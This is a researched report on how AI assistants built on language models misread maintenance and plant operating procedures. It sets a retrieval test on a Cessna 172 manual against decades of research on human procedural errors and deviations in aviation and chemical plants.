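# Errors When AI Assistants Interpret Technical Procedures for Safety-Critical Work

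## Written procedures and where an AI assistant enters

In safety-critical work, a procedure is an approved written set of steps for a task, together with its conditions, limits and warnings. Aircraft technicians follow procedures when they replace a fuel nozzle or adjust a control cable, and plant operators follow them when they start up a reactor or open a pipe that held acid. In the past few years, developers have begun to build AI assistants, based on language models, that answer workers' questions about these procedures in ordinary language. The worker types a question and gets back a paragraph instead of a list of pages.

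An AI assistant's answer is a misreading if it differs from the governing procedure in a way that could change what the worker does. It might omit a precaution, give a torque value from the wrong row of a table, or give an instruction for a different serial number. Very little research has followed workers who use these assistants on live jobs. Most claims about the danger combine tests of models on manuals with older research on how people get procedures wrong, and the connection between the two is inferred.

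### What a procedure contains

Removing a VHF antenna (the aerial for the voice radio) from a Cessna 172 light aircraft is a short task with most of the parts of a written procedure. The technician sets the MASTER switch to OFF, removes the four screws and washers that hold the antenna to the top of the fuselage, and pulls the antenna away to disconnect its cable. The task comes from the maintenance manual that Ha, Islam and colleagues used to test an AI assistant in *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026).

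Even these three steps contain more than a sequence of actions. The first, turning off the power, is a precondition for taking anything apart. The technician must then remove the screws before disconnecting the cable, because disconnecting it requires drawing the antenna away from the fuselage, which the screws prevent. The connector has one part number for the first radio and another for the second, so the last step depends on which antenna the technician is removing.

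Longer tasks add diagrams, limits (such as a torque range or maximum wear) and alerts. By convention, a warning in an aviation manual concerns injury or death, a caution concerns damage to equipment, and a note gives other information that helps with the job. These categories don't reliably show what a worker can skip. For example, the Cessna manual uses only a note for the instruction to keep the parts of each two-piece fuel injection nozzle together as a matched assembly. Ha and colleagues point out that manuals also typically omit details about common tools, such as wrench sizes, which technicians fill in from experience.

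Every instruction also has an applicability, meaning the machines, serial numbers, configurations and document revision it covers. Two aircraft of the same type in the same hangar can need different instructions because the documentation is specific to the owner and registration (Avers, Johnson and colleagues, 2012). Their report, *Technical Documentation Challenges in Aviation Maintenance*, covers a workshop that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held for airlines, manufacturers and repair companies. Manufacturers also revise their manuals periodically, and US rules require technicians to work from the current revision.

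A plant operating procedure has the same elements, but it governs a process that is already running or about to run. It usually has separate steps for start-up, normal running, shutdown and emergencies. It sets operating limits, explains what happens if the process goes outside them and how to bring it back, and lists the hazards of the materials and the protective equipment. Many steps depend on current readings, such as holding the temperature below a certain value until the pressure falls and then opening the feed. An assistant could restate such a step perfectly and still give bad advice if the plant is not in the state the worker described.

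A technical specification sets requirements for the finished work, such as a dimension, a grade of oil or a tightening torque, and leaves the method to the procedure. Workers look these values up often. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, observers of an engine change found that technicians consulted the manuals mostly for facts, such as torque values, and less for techniques.

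### Why workers ask an assistant

An often-repeated figure in this field is that technicians spend 20 to 40 percent of their working time looking things up in the manual. Ha and colleagues give this figure and cite Hobbs (2008), *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, a report for Australia's transport safety investigators. But the figure in Hobbs is 25 to 40 percent, attributed to the FAA, and it covers all time spent "dealing with" documentation, which would include reading the instructions and signing off the work as well as searching. Searching alone must take a smaller share, so an assistant that eliminated it would save less than 40 percent of a shift.

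Still, the paperwork is a real burden. At the FAA workshop, Bill Norman, who ran the repair business of the maintenance company TIMCO, described an Airbus A320 that left the runway because someone had cross-wired a connector in its anti-skid braking system. Avers and colleagues record that work on that connector required an airworthiness directive (a mandatory order from the regulator), 11 service bulletins from manufacturers and 62 references to the maintenance manual. The paperwork weighed 6.25 pounds. The technician had to go through all of it to find out which parts applied, and the airline's job card put some of the steps in reverse order.

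Technicians complain that their manuals are awkward, though they rarely find outright errors in them. In a US survey that Hobbs describes, only 18 percent agreed that the manual gives the easiest way to do a procedure, and only 13 percent agreed that its writer understands how they do maintenance. Most dealt with a difficult procedure by asking a colleague or finding their own way to do it. In a separate survey, about half of airline maintenance staff said they had used a "black book", a personal notebook of maintenance data, in the previous six months.

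So an assistant probably competes more with the colleague and the notebook than with the manual itself, which is a fair argument in its favour. A notebook goes out of date without anyone noticing, whereas an assistant can name the page its answer came from, provided someone keeps its document collection current. An assistant may also help most with unfamiliar work, where memory is least useful. Line technicians spend 15 to 20 percent of their time on work packages they have never done before.

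### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It builds an answer by repeating that prediction. If a fact appeared many times in the training text, the model usually reproduces it. If the fact is rare, such as one connector number on one aircraft, the model still produces a fluent sentence with a plausible number in it. The sentence is fluent because the model has learned how such sentences usually go, so its fluency is not evidence that it is true.

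Retrieval is the usual remedy. Before the model answers, a search picks passages or pages from a document collection and supplies them with the question. Ha and colleagues' system first converted an image of each of the Cessna manual's 961 pages into lists of numbers that represent the content of small patches of the page. It converted the question in the same way, word by word, and looked for the patches that best matched each word. The system then gave the five highest-scoring pages to GPT-4.1, which wrote the answer. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model from April 2025 that newer models have long since surpassed.

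In a test with 400 questions, the search ranked the correct page first for about 69 percent of them and in the top five for about 93 percent. In the remaining cases, the model had to answer from pages that lacked the necessary information.

The VHF antenna was one of those cases. The removal steps are on page 337. The search returned page 338, which has only a drawing of the installation, and four other pages. From these GPT-4.1 produced a tidy five-step procedure with references to the figures. It told the technician to disconnect the cable first, calling this essential for isolating the antenna electrically, and then to remove the screws. In the manual, the screws come out before the cable is disconnected. The answer also left out the MASTER switch.

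This answer is a hallucination, which is content stated as fact that no source supports. It is also a misreading, since a technician who followed it might start work with the power still on. A newer model might do better, especially one that can search again and turn back a page. But a model that has only those five pages cannot recover the manual's steps, so the right answer would have been that the pages do not contain the procedure.

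### From question to check

Colin Drury, a human-factors researcher at the same FAA workshop, divided the use of a maintenance document into four tasks, each of which can fail. The technician collects the right document, reads it, comprehends it, and executes the steps. An AI assistant takes over the collecting and much of the reading and comprehending, but the technician still executes the steps.

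With an assistant, the path has six stages. The worker asks a question, and the system retrieves passages. The model interprets what those passages require in this case, then restates it for the worker. The worker acts on the machine, and finally the worker or someone else checks that both the answer and the work agree with the procedure.

One question in the Cessna test was "What is the torque range for half-inch steel tubing with steel inserts?", and it caused no problems as far as the test went. Half an inch is the tube's outside diameter, and torque is the twisting force the technician uses to tighten the fitting. The question is good because it includes both the size and the material.

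Retrieval ranked the correct page, 246, first among the five pages it returned. Interpretation then meant finding the row for half-inch tube and the column for steel in that page's table. GPT-4.1 found both and restated the value as 450 to 500 inch-pounds, which matches the manual. It also named the table and the column heading.

The test ended there. On a real job, the technician would set a torque wrench within that range and tighten the fitting. To check the assistant's answer, the technician would open page 246, confirm that the manual covers this aircraft, and read the value in the table. A colleague might then test the joint with the wrench, working from the manual rather than the assistant's answer. A check is independent if the first person's or system's failure does not make it more likely to fail, so a colleague who asked the same assistant the same question would not provide an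 independent check.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended, and safety investigators still use his terms. The maintenance examples in the table come from Hobbs. The plant examples are invented for illustration.

| Type | What goes wrong | Aircraft maintenance | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The plan is right but the action is not the one intended | A helicopter technician moved without thinking to wipe up oil, and the engine intake swallowed the rag | An operator means to close one valve and closes its neighbour |
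| Lapse | The worker forgets an intended step | A technician locked the nose gear down with a pin, went to help at another gate and forgot the pin, so the gear would not retract in flight | A phone call interrupts an operator, who leaves a drain open |
| Mistake | The worker carries out the plan, and the plan is wrong | A technician followed a colleague's directions to a servicing cart and put the wrong oil in a generator drive | An operator uses the normal start-up steps after an emergency shutdown, which calls for an extra purge |
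| Violation | The worker knowingly departs from the rules | A manager insisted on a quick service of a flat nose strut when the manual called for a full one | A crew skips a leak test to make up time |

Any of the four can leave a latent error, one that stays hidden after the work is finished and does harm later. The deadliest single-aircraft accident in history began with such an error. After a tail scrape, a repair team replaced the lower half of the rear pressure bulkhead on a Japan Airlines Boeing 747. The repair instructions called for a single plate under three lines of rivets to join the halves. In part of the joint the team used two plates, which left one row of rivets to carry the load. The aircraft made more than 12,000 flights and went through six major checks after the repair before the bulkhead failed in August 1985, and 520 people died. In a plant, a technician might leave a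 shut-off valve closed beneath a pressure relief valve, and the error could go unnoticed until the pressure rises.

When a worker trusts an AI assistant's misreading of a procedure and follows it exactly, the error counts as a mistake. The worker remembered the steps and carried them out correctly, and the finished job matches the plan, so the error is hard for the worker to notice. A reminder to complete every step would not help, because the worker did complete every step in the answer. The classification is Reason's, but extending it to AI answers is an inference, and it does not establish how often workers accept an answer without checking it, a habit that researchers call automation bias.

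### Company announcements and measured results

Boeing unveiled a platform called Dataliner, developed with Microsoft, on 20 October 2026. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Boeing lance Dataliner, une nouvelle plateforme d'IA pour la maintenance aéronautique* (2026), it aims to bring together airlines' technical and operational data, improve maintenance planning and spot emerging risks. Dataliner is therefore mainly a planning tool, but it is indirectly connected to procedures because it will also underlie Maintenance Performance Toolbox, the service through which airlines use Boeing's technical documents. These stated aims are not evidence of how accurate its answers would be.

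Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, and documentation was among the first intended uses, as Aviation Week reported in *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. By November the two companies had extended their cooperation to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026).

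webAI Frontline is closer to the hangar floor. It holds a 34,000-page manual set on an iPad that needs no network connection. AirPro News' *WebAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search To 20 Minutes* (2026) reports that it cut search time for an engine change from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Even if that result holds elsewhere, it measures only speed, so a fast assistant that returned the drawing on page 338 would still score well.

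In the Cessna study, answers took about 17 seconds on average and cost less than a cent each. Over 100 questions, the assistant's answers had an average "semantic similarity" of 87 percent to reference answers. This score compares the wording of two texts and does not count correct answers. The torque answer was exactly right and scored 86.6 percent, while the answer about the injection nozzles scored 87.0 percent even though it left out the manual's explicit instruction not to mix parts from different nozzles.

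No technician used the system on a job. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the test questions and reference answers from the manual, and two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians reviewed them. The study therefore measures how well one assistant found and restated pages of one light-aircraft manual. Ha and colleagues did not time technicians searching with and without the assistant, or observe what anyone would do with the antenna answer.

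## How procedures fail in aircraft maintenance and chemical plants

Researchers have studied departures from written procedures for decades by reading incident and accident reports, surveying technicians and interviewing plant operators. These studies did not consider AI assistants, so any lesson about assistants is inferred. But they describe the workplaces that assistants are entering, and they help distinguish the failures that a correct answer could prevent from those it could not.

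Every method of studying these failures has gaps. Accident reports cover only cases where something went badly wrong, and investigators often can't establish what the technician was reading at the time. Surveys and interviews cover ordinary working days, but people can only describe errors they noticed and are willing to admit.

### Errors that technicians report themselves

In *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance*, Hobbs and Williamson (2003) analysed 619 occurrences in which something had gone wrong at work, as reported by licensed aircraft maintenance engineers in an Australian survey. The actions of maintenance staff contributed to 96 percent of them. Hobbs and Williamson classified the errors by type and found that memory lapses were associated with fatigue, and rule violations with time pressure.

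*Latent Failures in the Hangar* (Hobbs, 2004) reports that more than half of the errors in the same survey were memory failures, rule violations or "knowledge-based errors". Most of the memory failures were lapses, such as forgetting to put an oil cap back on. Knowledge-based errors come from not understanding the system or failing to solve a problem, and they are most likely when someone is working out how to do an unfamiliar task.

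The links to fatigue and time pressure are plausible, but they rest on people's own accounts. A technician who forgot an oil cap on a night shift may blame tiredness afterwards, whether or not it was the reason. The survey also has no comparison sample of jobs that went well. Technicians reported time pressure in 23 percent of the incidents, but we can't say how much it raises the risk without knowing how often they are under time pressure on uneventful jobs.

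An assistant that answers questions mainly affects knowledge-based errors, which it could prevent by answering correctly or cause by misreading the procedure. It would do little to help a technician who knows the oil cap goes back on but leaves it off.

Hobbs also describes a study in which researchers asked 25 engineers at two international airlines, every 15 minutes, whether their current task was routine, a familiar problem or an unfamiliar one. Across 666 observations, preparation, which includes interpreting the documents and collecting the tools, took more time than any other stage and often involved solving problems. Hobbs suggests that an ambiguity at this point can lead to an error that emerges only later in the task. Preparation is also an obvious time to ask an AI assistant a question, so a misreading would tend to enter the job before anyone has touched the aircraft.

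Maintenance engineers also often break rules deliberately. Over 30 percent of the Australian engineers said that in the previous 12 months they had decided to skip a functional check or an engine run, the tests that show whether a system works after maintenance. Over 30 percent also said they had signed off a task before finishing it, and over 90 percent said they had done a job without the correct tools or equipment.

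These figures don't give a rate per job, since a single skipped test in a year puts an engineer among the 30 percent. In a European study cited by Hobbs, McDonald and colleagues came closer to one by asking mechanics about their most recent task. Of those mechanics, 34 percent acknowledged breaking formal procedures on it.

Official records probably miss much of this. Over 60 percent of the Australian engineers had corrected a colleague's error without documenting it. Hobbs attributes some of this underreporting to punishment. At some companies, a technician who leaves an oil filler cap unsecured loses several days' pay or even their job.

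### Trying to follow a procedure and failing

Drury, Barnes and Bryant (2017) examined reports in which technicians had not followed procedures for *Failure to Follow Written Procedures*, a study commissioned by the FAA. They used 154 incident reports that aviation workers had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System and 94 accident reports from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. For each report, they recorded how the person had handled the procedure and what had contributed to the failure.

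| | Incident reports (154) | Accident reports (94) |
|---|---|---|
| **What the person did** | | |
| Tried but failed to follow the procedure | 60% | 60% |
| Chose the wrong procedure | 7% | 14% |
| Used no written procedure | 3% | 2% |
| Wilfully ignored the procedure | not listed | 7% |
| **What contributed** | | |
| The procedure document | 58% | 6% |
| The task itself | 14% | 26% |
| Management, norms and time pressure | 12% | 15% |
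| The person's background or condition | 9% | 3% |
| Unexplained | 1% | 32% |

The 60 percent in the top row covers people who had the procedure with them and tried to follow it but did not fully carry it out, typically because they missed one task. The category doesn't distinguish between misreading a sentence, skipping a line, and understanding a step but carrying it out wrongly, so 60 percent is not an estimate of how often people misread procedures. If a technician faithfully followed an assistant's faulty summary, an investigator would probably put that case in the same category, and the statistics would not show that an assistant was involved.

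Both samples produced the same figure, but this offers limited reassurance because they cover different kinds of flying. The incident reports came mostly from airlines, whereas only 9 of the 94 accidents involved airlines and 49 came from general aviation, which includes private flying. Trying and failing may be equally common in these different settings, or the category may be so broad that it would include most cases anywhere.

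Choosing the wrong procedure is the failure most like a retrieval error, in which an assistant works from the wrong pages. It was twice as common in the accident sample as in the incident sample, but the percentages correspond to only about 11 incident reports and 13 accident reports, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The document row needs the most careful interpretation. Drury and colleagues searched for incident reports in which the reporter had named a manual, chart, logbook entry or procedure as the main problem or a contributing factor. That search was bound to find documentation problems, so they decline to draw conclusions about how much documents contribute overall.

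The 6 percent from the accident reports is no better as an estimate. Of those records, 32 percent contained too little information to explain the error, and the full files from before 2009 were no longer available online. More than 70 of the 94 cases had only one contributing factor, which Drury and colleagues attribute to accident investigators looking for a primary cause. Investigators can tell from the wreckage that a pin is missing much more easily than they can find out that the instruction for fitting it was on the back of another page.

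Because reports alone could not answer these questions, the team then held more than 150 one-to-one interviews at eight organisations that write and use procedures, according to the FAA's *Aviation Mx HF Newsletter January 2018* (2018).

### Why the estimates run from 40.5 to 87 percent

Many of the figures on maintenance error come from the Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA), a tool that Boeing developed. An investigator uses MEDA to record an event, such as a cancelled flight, and the error that led to it, then works through a long list of possible contributing factors. About 50 airlines were using MEDA by 2004, according to Hobbs. In a review of over 3,000 error reports, the most common errors were parts not installed, incomplete installations, parts in the wrong location and crossed connections.

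These categories describe the state of the aircraft, so a missing part could mean that the technician forgot it, or that the manual or an assistant left out the step. An airline that introduces an assistant would therefore have to ask about it explicitly in its investigations. Otherwise, the airline could not tell from its error statistics what effect the assistant had.

Key, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 200 sources for the FAA in *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance*. They conclude that failure to follow procedures contributes to between 40.5 and 87 percent of maintenance-related events. The range comes from 13 publications published between 1995 and 2016, and they attribute its width to differences in the databases, aircraft types and years covered.

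The definition of a failure to follow procedures is also broad. It includes any departure from a written procedure or policy, intended or not, such as forgetting a split pin or deciding to work from memory. Researchers who classify borderline cases differently will get different totals from the same records. Because an event can have several contributing factors, even the 87 percent figure would not mean that perfect compliance could have prevented 87 percent of events.

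Later in the review, Key and colleagues give the same range, 40.5 to 87 percent, for unintentional errors alone, and cite six of the same 13 publications. But they also say that wilful violations account for 16 to 34 percent of all failures to follow procedures. If violations are that common, the range for all failures should be higher than the range for unintentional ones. The underlying studies seem to have counted different things, and the review does not separate them.

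The figures, which range from 40.5 to 87 percent, come from somewhat different questions about different sets of events, so it would be a mistake to treat the range as a margin of error around one true rate. I am also cautious about the reviewers' statement that the rate has stayed steady for two decades, because a trend is hard to establish from databases that differ this much.

The broad finding is still credible because study after study ranks procedures among the top contributing factors, but the exact percentages can't be used to calculate how many events an assistant might prevent.

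### How often plant workers deviate

Research on chemical plants relies more on asking the people involved. For *The realities of procedure deviance* (2024), Mendoza, Liu and colleagues at Texas A&M University interviewed 26 workers who used procedures every day at one chemical site in the southern United States, and 13 administrators from several sites of the same company, such as engineers, technical advisers and safety staff. The study compared "work as imagined", or how managers and procedure writers expect a job to be done, with "work as done", or how workers actually do it.

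The interviewers asked both groups what percentage of the time workers deviate from procedures, either by not using them or by not following them exactly. Workers put their own deviation at 30.8 percent on average, and administrators put it at 19.8 percent. Mendoza and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that managers underestimate deviation. The numbers alone are weak support for that, because answers in both groups ran from 0 to 90 percent, and with so much variation among 39 people, an 11-point gap could easily arise by chance.

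Three administrators had based their estimates on internal error reports, and those estimates averaged just 5 percent. An error report exists only if someone notices a problem and files it, so a manager who relies on these reports will see little of what happens on a normal day.

The reasons people gave also differed. Five of the 13 administrators thought that workers sometimes deviated unintentionally, but none of the workers mentioned this. The workers may still have made such errors, because people remember the shortcuts they chose but may never notice a step they overlooked. For the same reason, asking users how often an assistant misled them may undercount its errors.

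Most of the workers (20 of 26) gave personal reasons for deviating, such as believing that they knew a better way to do the task. Almost half said that they deviated more on tasks they did often, and over half said that they deviated less on tasks they did rarely. One worker explained that the procedure for loading a rail car alternates between steps on the ground and steps on top of the car, so it was quicker to finish all the ground steps before climbing up. Seven workers mentioned the influence of their work group. One said that a team may share only one copy of the procedure, and that everyone has their own way of doing things.

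Administrators put more emphasis on detail and safety information, while some experienced workers wanted a short checklist and complained of small steps that fill an entire page. An assistant can produce the short version in seconds, but it may omit details that the administrators included for a reason.

Hendricks and Peres, also connected with the Texas A&M group, had earlier surveyed a larger, international sample of operators. According to Mendoza and colleagues' summary, operators who deviated more from procedures also had more incidents and near misses. Deviation was more frequent among more experienced operators, and where procedures or the process for changing them were poor. In the interviews, length of service had no significant correlation with deviation, but 26 people are too few to rule out a moderate one.

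This makes it hard to blame deviation on careless individuals. Key and colleagues came to a similar view from research across several safety-critical industries, where failures to follow procedures were more strongly related to group norms, competing demands and the organisation's safety climate than to personality and attitudes. However, the survey evidence is correlational. Operators who already distrust procedures may both rate them poorly and ignore them, in which case rewriting the procedures would help less than the correlation suggests.

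### Where the consortium's percentages come from

Trade articles about plant procedures often quote the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group led by Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems. An abnormal situation is a disturbance that the automatic controls can't handle without the operators. The consortium's percentages can seem to contradict each other, mainly because they are percentages of different things.

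For the original study, *Common Operations Failure Modes in the Process Industries*, Bullemer and Laberge (2011) chose 32 incidents from 123 reports. They favoured recent refinery and chemical incidents with severe consequences and enough detail to analyse. Twenty of the chosen reports were public and 12 were private, and 21 of the incidents happened in the United States.

The analysts drew up the sequence of events for each incident, then marked every flaw in operating practice that, if corrected, could have prevented the incident or greatly reduced its consequences. Two people reviewed each case and settled disagreements by discussion. The analysts found 539 failures. The most common were poor analysis and communication of hazards (15 percent), weak leadership by first-line supervisors (12 percent) and inadequate programmes for continuous improvement (11 percent). Fifteen (3 percent) were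 failures to ensure compliance with an explicit policy on using procedures.

In their slides, *Abnormal Situation Management and the Human Side of Process Safety*, Bullemer and Laberge (2010) use a second figure from the same 539 failures, 8 percent, for the whole area of procedures rather than compliance alone.

Bullemer's *Properly Handle Abnormal Situations* (Chemical Processing, 2013) describes a follow-up study of 70 root causes that involved procedures. Of these, 40 (57 percent) concerned failures to carry out a procedure properly during an abnormal situation. Operators responded inappropriately in 15 of the 40 cases, failed to detect that the equipment or process was in an abnormal condition in 12, and did not understand what effect an action would have in 8. *Operating procedure key to process safety* (Dey, Hewitt and Morse, 2012) gives a similar figure for a different measure. It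 found that 59 percent of incident reports, which would be 19 of the 32, showed a strong need to cover abnormal situations when developing procedures.

*Improving Procedural Operations* (Morse and Ogden-Swift, 2014) lists "procedure not followed" (51 percent), "procedure wrong" (40 percent) and "procedure followed incorrectly" (6 percent) as causes. These percentages are the hardest to trace because the slides credit them only to a consortium study. They would fit 36, 28 and 4 of the 70 root causes, so they may well come from the follow-up, but the match could be a coincidence.

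If the 51 percent applies only to the causes that involve procedures, which are about 8 percent of the total, it amounts to roughly 4 percent of all the causes the analysts found. It would not mean that half of all plant incidents happen because someone ignored a procedure. The 40 percent is at least as important for an AI assistant, because an assistant that restates a wrong procedure perfectly will pass the error on to the worker and still get full marks on a test that compares its answers with the document.

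None of these numbers measure how often procedures fail in ordinary operation, because the analysts chose severe, well-documented incidents and had no comparison group of plants where nothing went wrong. Their work is more useful as a description of how failures happen. *Continuous Improvement for a Procedure Management System* (Kiff, Tharanathan and Bullemer, 2012), a follow-up patent application based on this work, divides the use of a procedure into stages. The operator has to recognise that a procedure is needed, get the correct one and perform it. The operator must also evaluate its effect on the process, decide whether to continue, deviate or abort, and report on progress.

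Their list of possible root causes includes wrong limits, equipment tags and sequences, and omitted hazards and preconditions. An assistant could introduce any of these into an answer even if the document is correct. But some other causes occur before or after anyone asks the assistant a question. For example, an operator who doesn't realise that the situation calls for a procedure won't ask about it.

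### Enforcing procedures or learning from deviations

People in both industries disagree about what to do when workers deviate from written procedures. Some want stricter compliance. Others see most deviations as sensible adaptations to procedures that don't fit the job, and would rather fix the procedures.

One reason to enforce procedures is that workers can't always tell what a step is for. The rail car loader's shortcut saves a climb, and it is harmless if the writer chose the order arbitrarily. If the order prevents an accident, the loader may not find out until one happens. Mendoza and colleagues describe this difficulty when they write that an experienced worker may "know (or assume)" that the order of some steps doesn't matter. The repair team on the Japan Airlines 747 also made what may have looked like a small change, and the aircraft flew for seven years before the bulkhead failed.

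A long run of successful shortcuts is poor evidence that they are safe. Key and colleagues describe how managers overlook unapproved methods as long as operations run smoothly, which teaches everyone that the methods are acceptable. Violations can also remove protection against other people's errors. Hobbs points out that skipping a functional check may cause no harm in itself but can let an earlier lapse go undetected. Mechanics who report more violations are also more likely to have been involved in airworthiness incidents.

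Safety organisations have taken procedural compliance seriously. The NTSB put strengthening it on its list of most wanted safety improvements in 2015, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety defines operational discipline as performing every task correctly every time, and ranks it as the second most important part of a safety culture, after executives' personal involvement.

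The case for adapting a procedure is that the written version is often worse than the worker's method. Workers told Mendoza and colleagues that they had to deviate because the procedures contained errors. Drury and colleagues note that the engineers who write maintenance procedures may never have done the task, and that many organisations don't test a procedure by watching someone use it. Technicians who report a problem may find that revisions are slow and get no reply.

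Some organisations also depend on the deviations they officially forbid. Key and colleagues observe that managers expect technicians to follow procedures fully, even though it is well understood that doing so would cause delays. Workers sometimes "work to rule", following every procedure exactly, instead of going on strike. This puts pressure on management only because the procedures do not describe a practical way to do the work.

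According to a critique of the compliance view published on the website of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), following the procedure does work well in some situations, including those where someone has anticipated the operating conditions. The consortium's incidents illustrate the limits of this approach. A rule to follow the procedure is little help to an operator who is halfway through it when the process behaves in a way the procedure's writer never considered.

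The correlation between deviations and incidents can't settle the dispute, because a bad procedure could cause both. It may lead workers to improvise without giving them the information they need to do so safely. People who favour enforcement and people who favour adaptation can still agree that a wrong procedure needs correcting and that skipping a functional check to save time is a bad idea.

In aircraft maintenance, a worker who finds a step that looks wrong has strong reason to stop and ask, because the aircraft is on the ground and waiting costs money but rarely puts anyone in danger. In a running chemical plant, pausing can itself be dangerous, since the temperature and pressure keep changing while the operator waits for an engineer to call back. It seems reasonable to give operators more discretion there, provided they know which steps they must never skip.

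Bullemer describes a compromise that the consortium recommends, in which a plant rates each procedure by how often people use it, how complex it is and what could happen if they don't follow it. For a critical procedure, the policy might require operators to have the document in hand and initial every step, while a simple routine task would need much less. This is more realistic than treating every procedure the same way, but it is harder to apply to aircraft maintenance, where a task such as refitting an oil cap can be frequent, simple and dangerous to get wrong.

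Bullemer also found that plant policies typically tell employees to follow procedures at all times but often don't make clear whether working from memory counts. With an AI assistant, a worker can also follow an answer about the procedure without opening the procedure itself, and may sincerely believe that this is compliance. A company that uses an assistant would need to decide whether the assistant's answers are ever an acceptable substitute for the document, which neither side of the older dispute had to consider.

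### Parked aircraft and running plants

In both industries, people depart from procedures far more often than official reports show, and most often on familiar tasks. Drury and colleagues cite an earlier finding that aircraft mechanics memorise the work cards for frequent checks and stop using them. The chemical workers described similar behaviour.

This suggests that many of the questions workers ask an assistant will be about unfamiliar tasks, where it could help most. However, workers are also least likely to recognise a wrong answer on these tasks. An experienced loader would notice if an assistant put the steps for loading a rail car in an absurd order, but someone doing the job for the first time might not.

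Documents are also a weak point in both industries. The refining magazine PTQ (2026) warns that different shifts and sites can have incompatible versions of a critical plant procedure without anyone noticing. An AI assistant that searches all the versions could accurately quote an obsolete one.

The main differences are in timing and feedback. A maintenance technician usually works on a machine that is switched off. If the technician fits a part incorrectly, often nothing happens, and the job looks finished. Hobbs quotes a manager who said that some problems were more than two and a half years old when they were discovered, by which time the mechanics had forgotten what happened. Such delays would make it hard to trace a fault to an assistant's answer unless the company kept a record of the question, the answer and the document version.

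Plant operators tend to get feedback sooner, but they may have little time to use it. Start-ups, shutdowns and other changes of state are particularly risky. Morse and Ogden-Swift quote a consortium member's estimate that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10 percent of its time in these transient operations, yet half of its process safety incidents occur during them. If that is right, an incident is at least nine times as likely in an hour of transient operation as in an hour of steady running. The estimate comes from one unnamed company, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

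In a chemical plant, a correct answer can also become wrong within minutes. Advice to open a valve may be right when the operator asks and wrong by the time the operator reaches it, whereas the torque for a fitting on a parked aircraft will be the same in ten minutes. To answer safely, an assistant would need current readings from the plant or would have to state the conditions its advice depends on, so that the operator can check them.

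The division between the industries isn't absolute. A plant mechanic who rebuilds a pump can leave a hidden fault just as an aircraft technician can, and an aircraft technician who tests an engine on the ground has to respond to the engine as it runs. The state of the equipment during a task is therefore a better guide than the industry when deciding where to allow an assistant.

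## Finding the instruction that applies

Technicians sometimes follow a procedure carefully and later find out it was the wrong one. When an AI assistant does much of the work of choosing the procedure, this error depends on retrieval, the search that picks pages for the model to read. Retrieval can return instructions for the wrong task, for the wrong machine or configuration, or from a superseded revision. It can also return the right page but miss others needed to complete the procedure.

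Almost all the evidence on these failures comes from software tests in which no worker carried out a job, so any effect on real maintenance is inferred.

### How retrieval ranks pages

The oldest method is keyword search, which looks for the question's words in the document. It works if the worker and the manual use the same words, but Ha and colleagues point out that one manufacturer's "washer" can be another's "spacer", and that a search for "bolt" can return far too many results.

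Semantic search tries to match meanings rather than words. It compares the lists of numbers that represent the question and each passage, so it can match a question about taking off an aerial to a passage headed "antenna removal". Hybrid search runs both keyword and semantic search and favours passages that rank high in both.

Many systems cut documents into chunks of a few hundred words or less before searching them. The Cessna 172 system kept whole pages but scored each one independently of the others.

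All these methods measure how closely a passage resembles the question. This works well for finding passages on the right topic, but it is a poor guide to whether an instruction applies, because the instructions for two versions of a part may differ by only a few words.

### Results from the Cessna 172 manual

The Cessna study uses a July 2007 manual for 172-series aircraft from 1996 onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the study's 400 questions, which are spread evenly over four groups of chapters and the four types of question in the table. The expert reviewers revised any that seemed unrealistic.

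| Type of question | Right page ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.50% | 91.50% | 95.00% |
| Diagrams | 47.33% | 75.50% | 84.00% |
| Cautions and safety | 77.50% | 90.50% | 94.50% |
| Specifications | 77.50% | 95.00% | 100% |
| All 400 questions | 68.95% | 88.12% | 93.37% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the top-five score as 92.87 percent. The four question types average 93.37 percent, so the higher figure fits the detailed results better. The difference is about two questions.

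The score, which the column headings simplify slightly, is the share of relevant pages that the search found, averaged over the questions. There were 100 questions of each type, so a count of successes would give whole percentages. A score of 47.33 means that the search earned partial credit on some questions that had several relevant pages. The 95 percent for procedures therefore doesn't mean that 95 technicians out of 100 would get a complete procedure. The first-place score for diagrams may also understate how well the search did, because one page of a figure spread over three sheets can't earn more than a third of a mark.

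Search still does worst on diagrams. They contain little text to match, and the manual restarts its figure numbers in every chapter, so many figures are called "Figure 201". One query was for the figure that shows how to install the GRS 77, a unit that senses the aircraft's attitude and heading. The search returned written procedures for the GRS 77 instead, because the right figure was titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation" and did not include the unit's name.

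The scores may also be higher than they would be in real use, because Claude wrote the questions from the manual and they tend to use its vocabulary. One question was which note applies to two-piece injection nozzles during removal for cleaning. A technician about to clean the nozzles may not know there is a note, and would probably just ask how to clean them.

### Right page, missing neighbours

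In the antenna failure, the search ranked the drawing on page 338 first, one page after the removal procedure on page 337. GPT-4.1 based its steps on the parts in the drawing, including removing any gasket and looking for leftover hardware. It left out the procedure's first step, switching off the power with the MASTER switch, probably because nothing in a drawing of an antenna suggests that step.

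If the system had automatically added the pages on either side of each result, GPT-4.1 would have received page 337. But this would not have helped with another question, about the caution for installing an avionics unit called the GIA63. The search found page 333, where the procedure begins, but the caution is on page 336, after two figures. Three of the other four results were pages on air data computers that mentioned the GIA63. A system would need to fetch the whole section, up to the next heading, to be reasonably sure of including the caution.

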